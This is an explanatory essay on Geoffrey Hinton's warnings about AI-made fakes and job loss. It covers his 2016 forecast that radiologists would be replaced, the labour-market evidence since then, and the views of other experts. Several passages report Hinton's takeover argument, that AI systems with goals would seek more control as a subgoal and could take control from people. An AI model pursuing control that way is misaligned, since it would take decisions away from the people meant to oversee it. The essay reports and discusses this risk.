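# Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI fakes and job loss, and how they compare with other expert predictions

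## Who Hinton is and what his warnings cover

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist. His research on artificial neural networks laid much of the groundwork for today's AI, and journalists often call him its godfather. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google and began to warn the public about the technology. His best-known warning is that AI may one day take control from people. From the start he has also warned that AI will flood public life with convincing fakes and put large numbers of people out of work.

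A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. It learns from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. A training procedure strengthens some connections and weakens others until the answers improve. Hinton studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and earned a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1978, when most AI researchers preferred to program explicit rules and thought neural networks hopeless. Between 1983 and 1985 he and two colleagues created the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to recognise typical features in a set of data. The Nobel Prize organisation highlights this work on its page *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, a way of tracing a network's error back through its connections to find out how to adjust each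 one.

AI researchers came to accept Hinton's approach after 2012, when he and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a neural network that won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Google bought their company in 2013 for $44 million. Hinton then worked half-time at Google for ten years and became a vice president. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

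This career left him with little respect for consensus. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in Stockholm in December 2024, he compared neural networks to continental drift, which geologists dismissed for decades. He advised young researchers to hold on to an unpopular idea until they know why it is wrong, though he added that most such ideas are wrong.

### Why he left Google

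Within a day, the press had settled on the simple story that Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023) is typical. Hinton had given reporters good grounds for this by writing on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He was correcting a *New York Times* article that he thought implied he had left in order to criticise the company. In follow-up posts, collected by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, he said that he might have overreacted and was only correcting a nuance.

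He gave a second reason for leaving Google that same week, in BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*: "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." He also told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about Google, which would be more credible once he no longer worked there. A few days later, on the American programme *PBS NewsHour*, he denied that Google had stopped him from speaking. In Bennett and Cuevas's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he explained that people who work for a company tend to "self-censor" because they think about the effect on the company.

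Since then he has shifted his emphasis back and forth between the two reasons. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he had left so that he could talk freely at a conference, according to the transcript in Metacast's *Godfather of AI*. Three months later he told the *Financial Times* that he had left because he was 75, no longer programmed as well as he used to, and had a lot of Netflix to catch up on. He thought that since he was leaving anyway, he could talk about the risks. Ma (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, took this as a denial of the press account.

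The two versions conflict over which reason came first, but probably over little else. Hinton was ready to retire, and retirement freed him to speak. Neither version supports the idea that he was a whistle-blower. He thought competition from Microsoft was pushing Google to release chatbots faster, but he called the company "very responsible" and never claimed to have left over something he saw inside it. His warnings therefore have to be judged on arguments that outsiders can check.

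### Misuse and takeover

Hinton divides the dangers of AI into misuse risk, which is harm done by people who use AI, and takeover risk, which is harm from AI systems that come to act against people. He told Bartlett that these were "two completely different kinds of risk" (transcript, The Singju Post). He thinks misuse makes up most of the risks and all of the short-term ones (transcript, blog.est.im).

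Hinton classes both fakes and job loss as misuse of AI. In Stockholm he began his list of urgent, short-term risks with job losses and the widening gap between rich and poor. He then named fake videos that corrupt elections, which he said was already happening, followed by cyber-attacks and engineered viruses. In all these cases, he said, "People are still in charge, but they're misusing it."

Job loss fits awkwardly into the category of AI misuse. Someone who forges a recording of a politician is misusing a tool, but an employer who replaces ten clerks with software is using it as its maker intended. Hinton groups the two because in both cases some people make the decision and others are harmed by it, and he has blamed unemployment from AI on "the capitalist system" and not on AI itself. But the two forecasts depend on different motives, since fakes require someone who wants to deceive,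 while job loss requires only a firm that wants to cut its costs, as a great many do.

Hinton argues that AI systems could take over because people will give them goals and the ability to set subgoals, and gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. He has consistently distinguished this risk from deliberate misuse. In September 2026 he was still separating a bad actor who gives an AI vicious goals from an AI that derives harmful subgoals from innocent ones, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

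Hinton's warning about an AI takeover has drawn attention away from his warnings about fakes and job loss, partly by his own choice. On *PBS NewsHour* in 2023, he named fake news and unemployment, said many other people were talking about them, and turned to the takeover risk he wanted to discuss. When the presenter, Geoff Bennett, said critics thought this a distraction from immediate harms, Hinton answered that those harms were important too and that he only wanted to add another. In his Nobel *Banquet speech*, Hinton (2024) listed echo chambers, surveillance, phishing, viruses and autonomous weapons as short-term risks. He did not mention fake videos, and his only reference to work was a hope that everyone would share equally in the gains from higher productivity.

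### Tasks, jobs and demand

A job consists of tasks. A call-centre worker resets passwords, explains bills, calms angry customers and decides when to offer a refund, and software may handle some of these long before it can handle the rest. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI can do six of a worker's ten equally long tasks, the job is 60% exposed. We can't tell from that figure whether the employer will cut staff, keep them and take on more business, or have them spend more time on the other four tasks.

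Displacement is the loss of work because a machine now does it, whether or not the worker finds another job. A displaced clerk who starts another job the next week is never counted as unemployed, and a graduate whom no firm hires may be unemployed without having been laid off. Someone who says that AI will "replace" workers could mean exposure, displacement or unemployment, and the numbers for the three can differ greatly.

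The effect of higher productivity on employment depends largely on demand response, which is how much more of a service people buy when it becomes cheaper. Economists measure this by elasticity, *e*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI lets each worker do *k* times as much and the price falls in proportion. Purchases then grow by a factor of $k^{e}$, each purchase needs only $1/k$ of the labour, and employment changes by a factor of $k^{e-1}$. If workers become five times as productive, employment stays the same with an elasticity of 1, falls by more than half with 0.5, and more than doubles with 1.5.

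Hinton uses this reasoning himself. He has said that if doctors became five times as efficient, people could have five times as much health care for the same price, and that patients would always want more. In the formula that is an elasticity of 1, so the number of doctors would stay the same even in his favourite example of a safe occupation. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he contrasted health care with call centres, where cheaper service does not make people complain about their bills much more often. He said AI will replace all call-centre workers.

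The interviewer objected that firms which use AI for simple requests let their staff spend longer on the difficult ones. Hinton expects AI to take over all of the staff's tasks, while the interviewer expects staff to keep some that customers value.

The formula also overstates employment in most real cases, because wages are only part of a price. If labour makes up half the cost of a service, making workers five times as productive lowers the price by 40%, not 80%. At an elasticity of 1, purchases then rise by two thirds and the firm needs only a third of its former staff. Whether demand will save an occupation therefore depends on labour's share of the cost and on whether the seller passes the saving on to customers.

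### What counts as a fake

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is false content that people spread with or without intent. If a campaign posts a forged recording of its opponent, it is spreading disinformation, and a voter who believes the recording and sends it to a friend is spreading misinformation. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Some deepfakes are jokes or openly labelled advertisements, so a count of deepfakes can include some that are not attempts to deceive.

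Hinton's warning about AI fakes covers two harms that need different evidence. People may believe something false, such as a speech that a candidate never gave, or they may stop believing true things because any recording could be a forgery. He said on *PBS NewsHour* that "nobody knows what's true anymore", which is closer to the second harm. Trust could fall even if few fakes fooled anyone, as long as people kept hearing that fakes were everywhere. His later claim that fake videos corrupt elections is much harder to establish because it concerns votes as well as false beliefs.

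### How to compare predictions

Experts who seem to disagree about AI are often answering different questions. It helps to ask five things about each prediction before comparing them.

1. What event does the person predict? "Massive unemployment" could mean one worker in ten or one in three.
2. By what date? A forecast with no date can never fail.
3. How likely do they think it is?
4. How bad would it be? Two people may both expect job losses, while one has in mind a hard few years for clerical staff and the other a permanent end to most paid work.
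5. Is the claim about what AI can do, or about what will happen? "AI can write a convincing fake news story" may be true for years before anyone shows that such stories change votes.

Hinton's most carefully stated forecast includes both a probability and a time frame. In Stockholm he gave a 50% chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to 20 years, though "smarter" has no agreed measure. His statements about fakes and jobs describe what will happen or is already happening, but most have no probability or date, and they usually leave out the size of the effect.

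In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The reply is sound as far as it goes. A small chance of a very bad outcome can justify acting now, and if the outcome never comes, that does not show the estimate was wrong. Hinton said similarly in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that nobody really knows what will happen and that he was "just sounding the alarm".

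The bus analogy is a defense of his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but not of everything he says about work. In the *Financial Times* interview he said flatly that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers" and that massive unemployment would follow. In the same interview he said people who tell you what is going to happen "are just being silly". It seems fair to treat the flat statements as predictions, which events can prove wrong, and to judge the hedged ones by whether the risk was worth raising.

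Hinton's probability estimates are hard to interpret without knowing which event and time period they cover. A week after he defended the 10% to 20% estimate, Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him in a headline as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". He could have changed his mind dramatically, but he could equally have been answering a question about a narrower event or a shorter period. The headline gives no time period.

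### Where his expertise stops

The fifth question also marks the limit of Hinton's authority. His University of Toronto biography says he designs learning algorithms and wants to show how the brain learns to see. He knows as well as anyone how these systems learn, and he is worth hearing on what they may soon be able to do, but he has not made a career of studying labour markets or voters. He told the BBC that he was an expert on the science and not on policy, and in The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton* he described himself as "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

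Whether a capable machine leads to a lost job depends on decisions by many people. A manager has to buy the system, a regulator may have to approve it, and customers have to accept it. Cheaper service may also bring in more customers. A deepfake changes an election only if voters see it, believe it and vote differently because of it. Economists and political scientists study these steps. In 2016 Hinton forecast that AI would soon replace radiologists at reading scans. The forecast was wrong, and he now says this was partly because he did not know enough about what radiologists do.

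Labour economists can understand employers perfectly and still get the next ten years wrong if they assume that AI will stay about as capable as it is today. Hinton is a better guide to how capable AI will become, though not a certain one. Before 2023 he thought that general-purpose AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and he then cut the estimate to 20 years or less. But he has admitted that he was "way early" in his prediction about radiologists.

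## 2016 to 2022: the forecast that radiologists would be replaced

In late October 2016, Hinton predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He was speaking at a conference on machine learning and business that drew about 600 people, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016). "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, as quoted from a video of the talk in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. Hinton's reason was that a machine would get far more experience than any doctor. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

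Hinton forecast that machines would do better than radiologists by October 2021, or by October 2026 at the latest, and both dates have now passed. His advice to stop training radiologists follows from this forecast only if reading scans is most of what a radiologist does. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, also separates the two, and thinks the forecast lay within Hinton's expertise and the advice outside it. Gans admits that he found the argument compelling at the time, and nobody on the stage pushed back.

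Hinton's advice was well timed on his own assumptions. According to a trainee writing in The New Republic, an American radiologist does a year of general medicine after medical school, then four years of radiology and one or two in a subspecialty. Someone who left medical school in 2016 would have finished in 2022 or 2023, by which time Hinton expected the machines to be better. In 2022 the Radiological Society of North America reported a worldwide shortage of radiologists. If training programmes had followed Hinton's advice, they would have cut off the supply of new radiologists at about that time.

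In June 2026, Hinton played down his remark about radiologists as "just a lecture at a hospital" in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He did say it at a hospital, but the version people quote comes from a conference, and he also repeated it to a journalist. By March 2017, radiologists on the forum AuntMinnie were discussing the journalist's article, in which Hinton mentions that the hospital audience had not liked the remark.

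### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known job forecast of the decade was *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. They estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne started with 70 occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task descriptions for each occupation and judged whether the best equipment of the day could do all the tasks if it had enough data. They then trained a statistical classifier on those answers. Its inputs were nine scores from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, for things they thought computers did badly, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. The classifier produced a probability of automation for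 each of 702 occupations, and Frey and Osborne called anything above 70% high risk.

So 47% is the share of workers in occupations above that threshold. Frey and Osborne said they were estimating what computers could do, not how many jobs firms would automate.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that people with the same job title do different tasks. They recalculated the risk for each worker, using a survey in which workers reported their tasks, and the share of American jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, for example, but only 24% of the clerks in the survey worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. In 2018 Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, also for the OECD, put the high-risk share at 14% across 32 countries.

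These lower figures come from correcting how Frey and Osborne described jobs, but they still rest on the same 2013 judgments about what computers can do. Some of those judgments are now outdated, since language models do a good deal of work that calls for originality or persuasion.

Frey and Osborne's estimate conflicted with Hinton's forecast about radiologists. They gave physicians and surgeons, the group that includes radiologists, a 0.4% chance of automation. They were scoring doctors' work in general, including care and negotiation, while Hinton was thinking about one task that a neural network could learn.

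### Radiology after 2016

The software did arrive. By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,104 AI devices for radiology, 76% of all the AI devices it had cleared, according to a count cited by the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Hinton said in June 2026 that about a hundred approved systems interpret scans, which is probably far too low, even though many of the 1,104 do other things, such as sharpening images.

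Radiologists were not replaced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Deena Mousa reports in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before.

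Radiologists' pay also rose. Mousa gives an average income of $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a different survey with a figure of $571,000. American consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same decade, so the real increase in Mousa's figure was closer to 10%.

People who think Hinton was wrong often cite the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, found that its radiology staff had grown by 55% since the forecast, to more than 400, which implies about 260 in 2016. The clinic uses more than 250 AI models, and its radiology department has an AI team of 40. Mayo is a famous hospital that grew much faster than the profession, so it doesn't represent radiology as a whole, but it shows that a hospital can use AI heavily while hiring quickly.

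Radiology caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists were burning out because each had more studies to read every year.

### Why better software did not mean fewer radiologists

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A study of radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, performing procedures and other activities. In the terms of the previous section, about a third of the job is exposed. A reader of Mousa's article fairly objected that much of the remainder was teaching and hands-on procedures, which not every radiologist does, and that the study also counted meals. For a radiologist who mostly sits at a screen, the exposed share is probably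 well over half. Hinton's argument was strongest for these radiologists, but they are also in demand.

Most of these tools also look for only a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist who wanted to cover a normal day's work with them would have to switch between dozens. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans. At Mayo, one tool measures the volume of a kidney and saves the radiologist Theodora Potretzke 15 to 30 minutes each time. She is happy to hand over the measuring, but she told Lohr that she would not give up the interpretation.

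AI tools can also be less accurate on unfamiliar scans. In 2017, a model called CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at spotting pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays, which seemed to fulfill Hinton's forecast four years early. But Mousa reports that a tool's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Hospitals use different machines and record data differently, and developers often leave blurred or ambiguous images out of the training set. One radiologist told her of a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because both show up as bright streaks. Among models whose number of test sites was reported in 2024, 38% had been tested on data from a single hospital.

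Having a doctor review the software's results does not automatically fix this, as the history of mammograms shows. The FDA approved an early kind of detection software for mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra per scan for using it. Researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who used such software caught barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without it caught 68%. Many of those using the software seem to have assumed that a film without a warning was clean. Medicare dropped the extra payment in 2018.

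Modern tools are far better, but someone still has to check what they flag. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to sort the true findings from the false ones.

Law, insurance and payment rules matter at least as much as accuracy. If a tool only assists or sorts cases, the FDA requires a licensed doctor to read the scan and sign. Software that works alone must meet a much higher standard, including showing that it will refuse scans outside its competence. Malpractice insurers are wary because one faulty program can harm many patients before anyone notices, and their contracts often cover only interpretations that a doctor has reviewed. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes,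 pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. An American hospital that let software read alone would therefore risk losing both its insurance cover and much of its income, while software that helps a radiologist work faster carries neither risk. This fits the data company MedScout's finding that payment decides which imaging tools spread and that hospitals buy them to handle more scans with their existing staff, as reported in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

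Finally, demand for scans grew. Radiology had seen a similar change when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, the switch made radiologists 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year, and no radiologist lost a job. American patients had 60% more imaging per head in 2008 than in 2000, partly because results came back in half the time and doctors could order scans that would once have taken too long to be useful.

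Hinton now lists first among the reasons his prediction failed that AI made reading scans cheaper, which raised demand for them. This explains part of the growth in scans, though probably not most of it so far. By one 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists used AI, too few to have greatly changed the price of a scan. Some of the effect comes from AI that speeds up the scanners rather than the reading. Americans have also grown older and more of them have gained health insurance, both of which would have raised demand even without deep learning.

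### Hinton's corrections

Hinton has corrected the forecast several times, and his corrections differ slightly. In May 2025 he told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He expected that within a few years "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most scans.

In January 2026 Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that he had misjudged the timing by "a factor of two or so", and possibly three, according to a summary of the interview. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* also reports that he admitted to a factor of three. A factor of two would move the forecast to late 2026, which has arrived without AI reading all scans, and a factor of three would move it to 2031.

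In June 2026 Hinton added that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student, who had a medical degree, did not much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. He still expected AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases". When asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today, he said he did not know.

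The story about the student is more convincing than the email. If Hinton had been talking only about image analysis in 2016, he would have had no reason to tell people to stop training radiologists. That advice makes sense only if he thought image analysis was essentially the whole job, as he more or less said in 2026.

### Wrong date or wrong mechanism?

If Hinton was only early, radiologists should start to lose work once machines can read scans alone, and there are signs that machines are beginning to do so. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes software that drafts preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings, rather than just one. The FDA has given it a designation for promising devices but has not yet approved it. European regulators have gone further. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026)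 reports that in September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won the first EU clearance for AI that closes a breast-screening case without a radiologist. The software may report only the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads every other case, though by Vara's figures about 97% of screening mammograms are normal.

The evidence for using the software without a radiologist is weaker than the clearance suggests. In a study Vara initiated of 460,000 women at 12 German screening centres, radiologists who used its software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not. But the radiologists were still reading the scans, and Constantin points out that regulators cleared a different mode. Vara itself says that screening programmes will not adopt the new mode right away.

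The other interpretation is that Hinton had the mechanism wrong, and that the forecast would not come true even at a later date. He assumed that once a machine did the main task better, employers would need fewer people. In radiology, the employer also needs someone to sign the report, take the blame for mistakes and talk to the surgeon, and cheaper reading leads to more scans. Kay Wu argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) that people should still be trained to read scans even when machines read them well, because doctors cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

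Gans finds the profession's good health reassuring about other jobs. He writes that radiologists were supposed to be the canary in the coal mine, and the canary is alive. I think this claims too much, because software that reads scans alone has barely entered hospitals. The record since 2016 shows that AI that assists radiologists does not reduce their number. It gives little evidence about AI that replaces their reading altogether, which is what Hinton was forecasting.

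I think Hinton was early about AI reading scans, by at least a factor of two, though the direction looks right. I think his jobs forecast left out most of the mechanism by which AI affects employment, so a later date would not fix it.

Breast screening in Europe may be the first fair test of the forecast. Programmes there have two radiologists read every mammogram, so screening 100,000 women takes 200,000 readings. If software cleared 60,000 of those women and two radiologists still read the rest, the programme would need 80,000 readings. Cheaper reading would not bring in many more patients, because the programme decides whom to invite, mostly by age, so these radiologists lack most of the protection that rising demand gave their American colleagues. If programmes adopt the software and still employ as many radiologists, to screen wider age groups or do other work, then the idea that automated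 reading reduces the need for radiologists was wrong even in the conditions that favoured it most.

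## 2023: the warnings Hinton made on leaving Google

The warnings about fakes and job loss that Hinton made on leaving Google in 2023 were much broader than his 2016 forecast about radiologists, which was checkable because it named an occupation and a date. He attached no date to either warning. He made them mainly in three interviews, with the *New York Times* on 1 May, *PBS NewsHour* on 5 May and the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which aired on 8 October.

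Cade Metz of the *New York Times* interviewed Hinton at his home in Toronto in late April. Metz ordered Hinton's worries by how soon they might come true, with the threat to humanity last. The immediate worry was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet, and that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". The next was that chatbots, which mostly helped workers at the time, could come to replace paralegals, personal assistants, translators and others who do routine work. Hinton said that AI removes "the drudge work" and might go on to remove more.

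Hinton's argument about fakes mostly concerned their supply. He found it hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from misusing AI, and he thought the race between Google and Microsoft might be impossible to stop. If so, more people will get better tools for making fakes. Whether the average person loses track of the truth also depends on how readers respond. They might, for example, stop trusting anonymous pictures and rely more on news outlets they know.

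Some fakes were already circulating. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, pointed to an image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that had spread online a few weeks earlier, and to Republican National Committee images that showed China invading Taiwan and banks failing if President Biden won a second term. Only the image of the Pope is a good example of what Hinton feared. The Republican images showed an imagined future, so a viewer could find them misleading but could hardly take them for news photographs.

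The warning about jobs is less clear because it covers both taking away drudge work, which changes the tasks in a job, and replacing paralegals, which displaces workers. Much of the passage is Metz's paraphrase, so we can't tell how far Hinton himself distinguished the two.

### From drudge work to "a whole class of people"

On *PBS NewsHour*, Hinton discussed fakes and jobs only briefly before turning to AI takeover. In the transcript that Bennett and Cuevas published, his comments on work were mainly about who benefits. He said higher productivity ought to help everybody but might help only the rich. That could happen even if nobody lost a job.

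Hinton preferred to talk about AI takeover partly because others were already covering the other dangers. He also thought it was the one danger on which rival countries could cooperate, since a takeover would be as bad for China as for the United States. He had told CNN on 2 May that it was very hard to stop countries from using AI to manipulate electorates, according to the quotations in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A government may want its own voters protected from fakes and still want to use fakes on a rival's voters.

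This reasoning explains why he did not expect a treaty on fakes, but not why he said so little about measures a country can take alone, such as labelling rules for fakes or support for people who lose their jobs.

By October his emphasis had changed. When Scott Pelley of *60 Minutes* asked him about the risks, Hinton said they were "having a whole class of people who are unemployed and not valued much", because machines now did what those people used to do. He did not mention fakes in the interview as broadcast. In CBS News' transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), fake news appears only in Pelley's narration, listed with biased hiring and policing software and battlefield robots.

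Two days later, Fortune (2023) called the labour market Hinton's biggest current worry about AI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one answer in an edited programme. Still, in May he had treated fakes as the immediate problem and jobs as a later one, and in October job loss was the first risk viewers heard him name.

Hinton's claim had also become stronger. A person who loses drudge work may keep a better job, but a class of unemployed people forms only if new work is also scarce. An accompanying CBS News article, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, reports that Hinton worried there might not be enough jobs to replace the lost ones. It doesn't explain why there would be too few this time, when earlier machines had also destroyed jobs. He argued that point at length only in later years.

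### Warnings without numbers

Hinton gave timelines for AI's abilities but not for fakes or job losses. On 3 May he wrote on Twitter that AI would become smarter than people in "5 to 20 years but without much confidence", and in October he told Pelley that in five years it might well reason better than people. Neither Bennett nor Pelley asked him how many people would lose their jobs, or by when.

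"A whole class of people" could mean all translators, a small group, or everyone who works in an office. The warning about fakes is just as vague. If a study in 2028 found that half of adults could not tell a generated photograph from a real one, Hinton's supporters could say the forecast had come true, while his critics could point out that nearly everyone still knew who won the last election. Both would be reading "not be able to know what is true" fairly.

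Hinton's defence was that the uncertainty was itself a reason to worry. He wrote in the same tweet that nobody really knew whether digital intelligence would overtake people, "which is why we should worry now". He had been no more precise in March, when a *CBS Mornings* interviewer asked him for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity and he answered that it was between 1% and 100%. The defence works for a danger that people could not undo, but less well for unemployment, because a government needs to know roughly how many people will be out of work, and when, before it can decide how much to spend on retraining them.

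### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Neither warning was new in May. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology, had published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asks whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". It also asks about nonhuman minds that might replace us and about losing control of civilisation.

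The letter has no dates or numbers either, since its signatories posed questions instead of making forecasts. But they did propose watermarks and provenance systems to help people tell real material from synthetic, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Hinton called that year for regulation in general terms and for a treaty against military robots, but in the three main interviews he proposed nothing specific about fakes or unemployment.

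By early May more than 27,000 people had signed the letter, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton did not sign it. He told CNN that if Americans stopped, people in China would not, and that it would be very hard to verify who was still working on AI. He had also told Metz that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned.

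He did sign the other well-known statement of that spring, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May. It is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them. The statement does not mention fakes or jobs. In the press release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, names misinformation among the immediate risks, but few people who saw the headlines would have read that far.

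Hinton signed the one-sentence statement, which left out his warnings about fakes and job loss, but not the letter, which included them. This is weak evidence of how much he cared about those two problems, because he objected to the letter's call for a pause. His choice probably did affect how the public heard him. The statement also committed the companies to very little, since their chief executives could sign it without accepting a pause, a watermarking rule or any liability. Critics of the extinction debate soon made a similar point.

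### Colleagues who disagreed

The two men who shared the Turing Award with Hinton disagreed with each other. Bengio said on 3 May that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but more optimistic, and that simply saying we are doomed did not help. He told the Associated Press, in an article that Fortune (2023) carried, that his main concern was people using chatbots to destabilise democracies, for cyber-attacks and for disinformation. Hinton had warned of a flood of false material online. Bengio was more specific about deception, noting that a user can have a conversation with a chatbot and think it is a person.

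LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". At a press event in Paris in June, he said that machines would one day outsmart people, but not for many years, and that engineers would make them safe as they built them. He compared AI to the turbojet, as Taylor (2023) reports in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. Nobody in 1930 could have said how to make a turbojet safe, he argued, because it hadn't been invented yet, but turbojets later became extremely reliable.

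The jet comparison suits accidents better than misuse. Engineers make a jet safe by preventing failures, but an image generator that produces a convincing fake for a forger is working properly. A safe machine can also still replace a worker. LeCun had a separate answer on jobs. In remarks to the BBC that month, covered in NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* (2023), he denied that AI would cause permanent job losses. That leaves room for temporary losses, such as a translator spending four years out of work before retraining. LeCun and Hinton could both have accepted that many people would lose their jobs, but they disagreed about whether enough new jobs would follow.

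In May 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun was still arguing that exaggerated claims about AI were the real danger, because people make life-altering decisions based on them. He said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and then cause human extinction.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded the Google Brain research team, also concentrated on extinction. *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI* (Lang, 2023) records that in June 2023 he wrote that he did not understand how AI posed this risk and asked whom he should talk to. By the end of October he had told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which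 anyone can download and adapt. A licensing law would burden smaller open-source developers.

Hinton replied on Twitter that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat was a data point against this "conspiracy theory". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports the exchange. His reply is a fair defence of his sincerity, even allowing for his other accounts of why he left. But Ng was talking about companies, which can make use of a warning that a scientist gives in good faith.

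Aidan Gomez also had a stake in the matter, since he ran the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton had invested. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Gomez called talk of an extinction-level event harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts".

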